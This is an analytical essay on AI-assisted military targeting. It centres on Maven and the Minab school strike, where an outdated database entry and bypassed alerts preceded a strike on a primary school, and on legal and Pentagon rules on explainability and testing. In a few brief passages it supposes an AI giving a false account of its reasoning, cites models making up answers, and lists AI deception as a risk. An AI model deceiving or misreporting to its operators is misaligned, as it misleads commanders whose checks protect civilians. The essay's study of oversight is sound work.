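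Asking Kumashiro's question would catch many blunders, but it would also have ruled out Move 37. Coffman's confidence figure is more promising for strange plans, provided that someone has checked that, for example, plans the AI rates at 80 percent succeed about 80 percent of the time. Few armies fight often enough to check this.

Hawkins suggests that staff should be able to question a plan and develop it with the AI. This may work better than Hill and Blair expect, because a commander can check whether a plan is sound without knowing how the AI arrived at it. In Simpson's example, the tank should go into the town if the enemy has no infantry there and the tank can reach the bridge in time. Staff can check both conditions with a drone and a map, even if the AI's account of its reasoning is false.

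Hill and Blair's best reply is that some plans will rest on thousands of small probabilities, with no single fact to check, and that some decisions will leave no time to check anything. That is probably true of defending a ship against a swarm of missiles. But a campaign like Grant's takes weeks, and a staff that can't check everything can at least check the assumptions that would cause the most deaths if they were false. Agreement among AIs can't replace these checks, because if every AI relies on the same intelligence report and that report omits the infantry, they will all recommend sending in the tank.

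## Maven and the Minab school strike: when the data, not the network, is wrong

An outdated intelligence record contributed to the deaths of more than 100 children on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The school stands on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and a US target database still listed the building as a military site. American forces were planning their strikes with an AI system called Maven. Most of the evidence points to the data and the people responsible for checking it, though many people assumed in the following days that the AI had made the mistake.

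### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Project Maven began in 2017 with a narrower job. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, according to Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Engineers built models to search the video and alert an analyst to anything interesting. The company Palantir has since developed the Maven Smart System, which covers every step from raw data to a proposed strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and press accounts of the campaign describe roughly this sequence:

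1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence, and combines them in one picture of the battlefield. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems.
2. It suggests targets. The AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving ones, as Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports. Fixed sites such as bases usually come from lists that intelligence staff have compiled over decades.
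3. Anthropic's language model Claude joined the system in late 2024. It scans and summarizes documents, and the combined system can list, for example, all known missile batteries in order of importance.
4. For each target, Maven gives coordinates and proposes a unit, a direction of attack and a weapon.
5. Legal advisers review the target, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves or rejects it.
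6. After the strike, the system goes through the damage reports and draws up a new list within minutes.

Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to the choice of targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A source told The Independent that Claude helps staff get through intelligence reports faster and that people decide what to strike. Both accounts could be true, since Claude could rank targets and people could approve them, though a ranking affects which files busy staff open first.

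Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to coordinate targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a careful check took an analyst three hours, 125 analysts would have to be working at all times to keep up. Fixed sites should be easier to check because staff can do it before a war begins, and the United States had years to check the building in Minab.

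### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of possible targets. Each target has a number and one office responsible for keeping its entry current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and that staff still enter much of the data by hand. An automated replacement is years behind schedule.

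Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school building and the base, and the building got its own entrance. By 2017 an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry. A US official told AP that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school (Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026)).

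The software that staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts warning them to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

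It is still unclear what the commanders thought they were attacking. The Decoder describes the entry as a naval facility. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another said there was an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the military had confused the two.

People should have checked the target at several points. Reviewers normally recheck a planned target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab. If nobody did, the military failed to use an AI tool that might have found the fence and the new entrance.

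Military doctrine also includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. But a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is also unclear whether Central Command vetted the target and which commander approved the strike.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated imagery is common and that an image is only the start of a targeter's work. He told AP that the Pentagon's list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, was known to be out of date. His old office had been updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff.

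### What the Pentagon has not published

The reported death tolls differ, even among those attributed to Iranian state media. In March, The Washington Post cited state media as reporting at least 175 dead. AP reports the state media figure as 168 dead in total, while Cohen reports it as 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Its count is the easiest to check because it is based on individual names.

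According to Michigan Public (2026), the formal investigation began in March, after a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. A general from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but Central Command kept them. A US official told CNN that the delay was due to years-old failures that needed further examination. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the wider review of imagery and other intelligence that usually follows a notable strike. CNN's sources called this unprecedented. The official said the investigation had replaced that review.

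In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth had said only that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". President Donald Trump first said, "I don’t think it was us", and later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the attack. The report is not known to have been released since. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still examining US accountability under the law of war in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

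### Whether AI had a part in it

According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that the error was human and "unlikely to have been the result of new technology." Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades.

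Other accounts suggest the software may have played a larger part. Klare writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities as planners prepared for the war, and that staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks of preparation. The Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

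These accounts are compatible. People could have left a wrong entry in the database for ten years, and software could then have moved it toward a strike before anyone reread it. The officials' statement explains why the entry was wrong, but it does not establish whether Maven ranked the building highly or whether a staff with fewer targets to process would have caught the mistake. The statements also came from anonymous sources in the first weeks of the investigation.

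Maven's logs might settle much of this if they show which list the building came from, what priority the software gave it, and who opened the file and for how long. The Pentagon has not made any of this information public.

Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than people can. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But AI has this advantage only if someone gives it access to the listings. If Claude had summarized a file that left out the 2019 note, it could have summarized the file accurately and still repeated the file's error.

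Maven's object-recognition networks also have weaknesses. They were about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, their accuracy fell below 30 percent. Those figures are old, and they matter more for identifying a truck from a drone than for a building that had been on a target list for years. Even a network that recognized buildings perfectly would not have helped if nobody had used it to check this one again.

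### Explaining the ranking and explaining the data

Suppose that Maven did rank the school as a target, and that it could give a completely faithful explanation of its output. The screen might have read, "High priority. Naval facility inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, close to other approved targets, within range of available missiles." Each part of this could accurately report why the software ranked the school as it did, and an officer who read it would have become more confident in the strike.

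The officer instead needed data provenance: where a piece of data came from, when someone recorded it, and who last confirmed it. For the same building, a provenance display might have read, "Listed as a naval facility. Latest image used: seven years old. Unresolved analyst's note from 2019: possible school." This also explains why the system treats the building as a military site, by tracing the label back to a person's old entry. Nobody has to understand a neural network to produce or read such an explanation.

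Even a bare date can help a short-staffed team choose which files to check first. Suppose a list has 1,000 sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance per year of changing its use. The chance that an entry is wrong after t years is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, or 1 percent after one year and 9.6 percent after ten. If 900 entries are a year old and 100 are ten years old, about 19 will be wrong, 9 of them recent and 10 old. Staff with time for only 100 checks would find about two errors by choosing files at random, and about ten by starting with the oldest.

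The reported alerts complicate this argument, because commanders were in effect warned that the data was old and went ahead. They may have done so because the warning was too common to be useful. If 900 of the 1,000 entries were ten years old, almost every file would carry an alert, and the alerts would do little to help them decide which to open first. The alerts would still have been a good reason to delay, since about 86 of those 900 sites would have changed use.

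A specific warning is harder to dismiss than a general one. "Intelligence more than five years old" could apply to half a country, but "an analyst thought this was a school" applies to one building and prompts the reader to ask whether it is a school. The military had the specific warning in one tool and the general one in another. If engineers had connected the two tools, the alert could have included the analyst's note.

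The software could also have blocked any old entry from going to approval until a named person had compared it with a recent image. The delay would be a serious problem when the target is a moving missile launcher, but the building in Minab could not move, so its entry could have waited a day.

According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want AI to automatically check the database against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check would probably have flagged this school. But an enemy could easily exploit it, since anyone can list an ammunition depot as a kindergarten. The check is therefore more useful for referring a site to a human reviewer than for removing it from the target list.

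A bill that three House members introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In the Minab case, an officer could have met that requirement by looking up the building in the DIA's database, a non-AI source that was wrong. The check would have worked only if the second source was recent and did not derive from the old database entry, so additional reports that copied that entry would not have helped.

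Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven at its start, told The Washington Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data "is your biggest challenge". He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. If he is right, the military would still have too few people to act on better displays.

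### Anthropic's limits on Claude

Anthropic does not allow the military to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The Trump administration said the company's objections made it a "supply chain risk" and began replacing Claude with rival models. Anthropic sued in March. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon had reportedly attacked Iran with the help of the "very same tools" within hours of the government's measures against the company. Futurism also reports that the military kept using Claude during the offensive.

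The lawyers' point is good if the label means that Claude gives bad answers, because a military that believed this would hardly depend on it in the first hours of a war. But an army can also worry that its supplier won't let it use a product when needed. A commander whose plan relies on a model has reason to fear a refusal halfway through, even if the model is excellent.

The limit on autonomous weapons raises the question of whether the model itself is reliable enough, and the two sides disagreed about this less than their quarrel suggests. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". By his account, Anthropic's rule did not forbid anything that US forces were doing in Iran. The rule would matter more in the future that Palantir expects. According to people who described the company's plans to Albergotti, language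 models could then suggest strategies or even make targeting decisions on their own.

Stanley's testimony is the Pentagon's most confident statement about reliability. After citing the 13,000 targets, he told Congress, "The question now is not whether it works", and turned to how the Pentagon could extend it to three million users. His figure is evidence that the system can handle a very large number of strikes, but not of how many hit what the planners believed was there. If the planners were wrong about one site in 1,000, 13 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place, and the total would still be 13,000.

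Kane and Chaudhry are more doubtful about the language models. They cite a 2025 test in which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and they warn that people may defer too much to fluent recommendations with exact coordinates. The test mostly measured recall, and summarizing a supplied file is easier, so these rates are a poor guide to how often Claude erred in Maven.

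The Minab strike supports adding an automatic check on targets but gives no reason to remove human approval. Advocates of autonomous weapons could point out that people approved the strike and apparently bypassed the warnings. Software that compared recent images of every target without exception might well have done better, but the military could run that comparison and still require a person's approval as the last step. Anthropic's rule would not have protected the school, because it restricts weapons that act without a person.

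By May the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from providing services to the military and recruited OpenAI and others in its place, Klare reports. On May 1 it raised the number of AI suppliers authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had not expanded its capacity to evaluate models accordingly, though its own strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of release. Any confidence officers had gained in Claude does not carry over to its replacements, which will make different mistakes, although all the models would probably make the same mistake if given an outdated entry about a school.

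### What Congress heard in September

On September 16, Congress held a hearing on these questions. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including experts from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

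Some members of Congress had found human approval more reassuring. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he was confident a human was in the loop during strikes. He was probably right, and the reports about Minab are consistent with his claim. But approval adds little when the person giving it has no evidence beyond what the software used, as in some of the Israeli reviews in Gaza.

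The reported events in Minab can be explained without automation bias. Commanders who bypass an alert to check again are putting speed ahead of the warning and, at least on that point, trusting the machine less than they should. Klare reports, however, that many observers fear automation bias will lead to more strikes like this one, and Kane and Chaudhry call the bias well documented in research on people working with machines.

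As late as November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. It would be especially useful to know how old the entries were for the sites that US forces struck on February 28, and how many alerts commanders bypassed that day. If the school's entry was unusually old, the military may have made a single terrible mistake. If hundreds of other entries were just as old, some of those sites may also have changed use without the targeting staff knowing.

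## What the law and Pentagon rules require: reasons, or tested reliability

Under the law of war, whoever approved the strike on the school in Minab had a duty to check what the building was, regardless of Maven's role. The most detailed treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but many of its rules also bind non-members as customary law. The rules on weapons and attacks require people to know certain things before they attack, but don't mention explanations or error rates. Lawyers disagree about whether a good test record can supply the required knowledge.

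### What the Protocol requires

Under Article 36, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The law prohibits, for example, weapons that soldiers cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot control. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) cites the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system used in the Yugoslav wars. The international tribunal in The Hague regarded it as indiscriminate because it could not hit specific targets in Zagreb. The tribunal objected to the rocket's inaccuracy, and engineers' knowledge of how it worked did not make it lawful. An army can measure the accuracy of an opaque system too.

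Test results help only if the system performs similarly in war. Kwik and Van Engers write that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably, and opacity makes that possibility hard to rule out. But the law doesn't require perfect accuracy, and reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only in daylight.

Articles 51 and 57 apply to each attack. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, even with accurate weapons, such as bombing a whole neighborhood because one apartment contains arms. It also prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to minimize civilian harm. Because these rules concern expectations, they don't penalize a commander for a reasonable mistake made in good faith.

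Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand, and that a trace of the algorithm would be little use with lives at stake. They want engineers to make systems interpretable during development in order to find weaknesses and warn commanders about them. They cite the Patriot missile system as a case in which nobody passed on the warning.

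The law also imposes duties after an attack. States must act against violations, and according to Kwik and Van Engers, a force whose weapon malfunctions must find and correct the cause or withdraw the weapon. Test records are least useful here, because they help predict how often a system will fail but don't explain why it failed this time. For this and other reasons, Kwik and Van Engers argue that using a fully opaque system could violate the law.

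The word "fully" matters because engineers who can rerun a stored network on altered pictures may find the condition that triggers an error without understanding the weights. They can't do this if the drone destroyed its only copy of the pictures when it hit the target.

### The Red Cross position and the talks in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a stricter rule. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal concerns a weapon's effects, so an army that knows its drone mistakes buses for trucks in fog can explain some of those effects without understanding the drone's internal calculations. An error rate alone would fall short, because it doesn't explain any of the failures it predicts.

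Governments have discussed new rules for autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Their mandate called for experts to propose elements of an agreement before a review conference in November 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations wanted regulation or a ban. No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026, so the general law of war and each country's own policy governed their use.

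### What the Pentagon's texts require

The Pentagon's policy comes closer to requiring reasons. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, and to be able to audit its data sources and documentation. For a network that identifies tanks in pictures, the Pentagon could satisfy this by recording where the training pictures came from, how engineers trained the network and how soldiers should use it, without anyone having to know why it labeled a particular truck as a tank. The "reliable" principle requires testing throughout a system's life, within explicit and well-defined uses.

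These principles apply to weapons through Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon. The directive can't require a person to approve every target as well, because no autonomous weapon could then comply.

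The directive is more specific about testing. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off the attack or ask an operator. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes the Pentagon's research and engineering office responsible for minimum thresholds and defines minimizing failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels".

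One line does mention explanation, requiring designers to choose appropriate technology and data that the people concerned can inspect and audit, and that are "explainable by relevant personnel". This means people must be able to explain the technology, but the weapon doesn't have to explain its outputs. An engineer who can describe the network's design, training data and known weaknesses might satisfy this requirement. A stricter reader could object that explaining a technology includes accounting for what it does. Outsiders can't easily tell which reading reviewers use, because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

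The directive requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend an occupied base against incoming missiles, which seems to describe Patriot's automatic mode. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that skip the review under either provision must still be tested.

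A larger gap concerns software that recommends targets. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to a platform such as Maven, even though Maven's output can lead to a strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole sequence of steps leading to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order targets companies' own limits, such as Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons. Without those limits, more depends on what the law and the Pentagon's own policies forbid. The Pentagon also aims to adopt new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to test them.

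The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but doesn't mention explanation. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Controllability means that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action.

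It does contain one rule that makes test results more dependable, which is that companies must not be able to change a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, soldiers are more likely to use the version that was tested.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The memorandum does not require officials to delete the directive's line about explainable technology or prevent them from doing so.

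Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about testing. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by software's targeting recommendations. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

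### Whether test results can replace reasons

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, addressed the legal question in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an article on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at West Point. He asks whether test results are enough to "explain" what an AI system does when nobody knows how it turns inputs into outputs. The system may have been reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and the same logic could later cause a disaster. For example, a network might recognize tanks by the mud around them.

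Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a threshold for each use. He doesn't conclude that every opaque system is unlawful. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might need ten out of ten, while other uses of force would need a high score. On this view, tested reliability can be enough if the threshold suits the harm at stake.

Boothby wants testers to list everything that can make a system go wrong, from hacking to deception by the AI, and to test for all of it. Kwik and Van Engers cite computer scientists who say that nobody can write a complete list for a complex task. If they are right, no tester can fully meet Boothby's standard, and a state has to decide how much unknown risk it will accept.

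Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders need to know the reasons behind an AI's targeting decisions. Sullivan accepts that AI may identify targets more accurately than people do. But a commander has to decide honestly, from the available facts, whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. Proportionality also requires weighing civilian harm against a military advantage that changes as the war goes on. If an AI does the weighing and nobody can see how, the commander has lost control of the judgment. Sullivan adds that a target is hard to verify without knowing what information led to its selection.

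The argument about proportionality is convincing for a system that weighs everything itself and reports only "strike" or "don't strike", but much weaker for one that estimates how many people are in a building. If the estimate's margin of error is known, a commander can use it much as he would use a scout's estimate, and still do the weighing himself. Sullivan's point about verification is a reason to require evidence about the target, such as a recent image of a rocket launcher in the yard, rather than an explanation of how the network works.

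People make mistakes too, but Boothby thinks that others can understand a human error, forgive it and learn from it. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts an episode that supports this. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, his snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorized his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. His good reasons hadn't prevented the mistake, but anyone investigating it could check the three reports behind his decision.

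### One strike, judged twice

Suppose a system reports that a house is being used to store rockets. The commander approves a strike, expecting it to kill two neighbors. The house turns out to contain 40 civilians and no rockets. Whether the commander broke the law depends on what they knew at the time and what feasible checks would have revealed.

In the first case, the screen gives reasons: men carried long crates into the house on three nights, and a truck outside had earlier visited a launch site. The commander watches the footage, sees crates of the right size and has an analyst confirm the truck's movements before he attacks. Investigators later learn that the crates held water pipes. The commander probably acted lawfully, because a reasonable officer could have drawn the same conclusion. But if the footage had also shown children going in and out, and he had never opened it, the explanation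 would count against him, because he would have known from it where to look.

Whether the explanation was faithful matters less, because the crates and the truck were real evidence that the commander had checked, even if the network had responded to the shape of the roof.

If the screen showed only "rocket store" and a measured error rate of 5 percent, the commander could still estimate the harm. If a wrongly identified house would typically hold 40 people, the expected number of civilian deaths is 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4. The legal test isn't a formula, but the commander can weigh this estimate against the value of destroying the rockets. Browne and Bailey use the same 5 percent figure to argue that an acceptable error rate depends on whether the AI controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations.

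The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test conditions match those at this house. If testers measured the 5 percent error rate in open country and the rate in towns is 30 percent, the expected number of deaths is 14, and nearly a third of such strikes would hit an ordinary house. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a house is civilian in case of doubt, and it would be hard to argue that a 30 percent chance of error leaves no doubt.

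Responsibility then depends largely on the system's instructions. Boothby thinks commanders may assume that a system issued by their state is lawful, provided they use it within the limits the state has set. If the instructions allowed use in towns, much of the fault lies with the people who tested and approved the system, but if they limited it to open country, a commander who used it in a town is at fault.

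Article 57 requires feasible checks on this house, and an average over other houses doesn't meet that requirement. Even if the 5 percent figure were accurate, a commander who had a drone overhead and an hour to spare would still have to check the house.

Some lawyers once expected explanations to make responsibility easier to assign. *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) described operators who would study a weapon's explanations in simulations, decide which tasks to delegate to it, and answer for that decision. An army could also assign responsibility using test results if a named officer signed for each permitted use. That officer would answer for the 40 deaths, but investigators would still need to find the cause of the error before they could tell other units whether to stop using the system.

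### Who should decide what to trust

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, thinks lawyers and engineers already have too much influence. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that three groups mean different things by trustworthy AI:

- Engineers mean technical assurance, such as resistance to poisoned data and success in formal laboratory tests. Plummer expects this to produce systems that are elegant, secure and brittle.
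- Lawyers and compliance officers mean explainability, a person in the loop and systems that work with allies' equipment. Plummer thinks these goals do more to ensure that there is someone to blame than to win wars.
- Operators mean that a system is reliable, easy to use and tough enough for the battlefield. The measure is whether they actually use it.

Plummer wants the operators' definition to be decisive because their lives depend on the system. He proposes asking whether the system works with poor communications, whether it reduces its users' mental load, whether they can connect it to other command-post systems without an engineering degree, and whether it fails gracefully or catastrophically. He also proposes that Congress require a formal operator trust assessment before production or deployment, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer settle conflicts between the three definitions.

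Operators can answer the first three questions better than anyone. The fourth is harder because they may never see the failure that matters. Suppose a system picks a wrong target once in 1,000 uses, and each of 100 operators has used it 200 times. The error will have happened about 20 times across the group, but about 82 of the operators will never have experienced it. Most would honestly report that the system is safe. Operators also can't see whether someone has poisoned the training data, and they may not learn that a target was wrong at all. In 2003, Patriot crews' trust in their system contributed to the shootdowns.

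Plummer's proposal partly allows for this, since officials would weigh the operators' assessment against cybersecurity and operational testing. Operators should be able to veto a system they find unusable, even if it is certified. But their approval shouldn't be enough to field it, because evidence about rare errors has to come from pooled records and tests with known answers.

### The office that checks the tests

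Under Directive 3000.09, the military services test their own autonomous weapons. The research and engineering office oversees developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its design requirements. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing, which checks whether the system works in realistic conditions. The director also approves test plans for major programs, judges whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the standard, and sets the rules for retesting after software changes and for collecting data once a weapon is in service.

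In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said an internal review had found redundant work. The services must still test their systems, but fewer people outside each program can now notice when a service has tested a drone only in the desert, or has counted thousands of frames from a few flights as separate trials. AI adds to their work because engineers may retrain a network many times after its first evaluation.

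The June 2026 memorandum could make up for some of this. It called for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. These would make individual tests easier to run and compare, though experts would still have to question the results.

The number of weapons to test is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons to begin operating by October 2027 and quickly build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. If officials also remove the directive's requirement for explainable technology, reviewers will depend almost entirely on test results, with about half as many people in the operational test office to check them.
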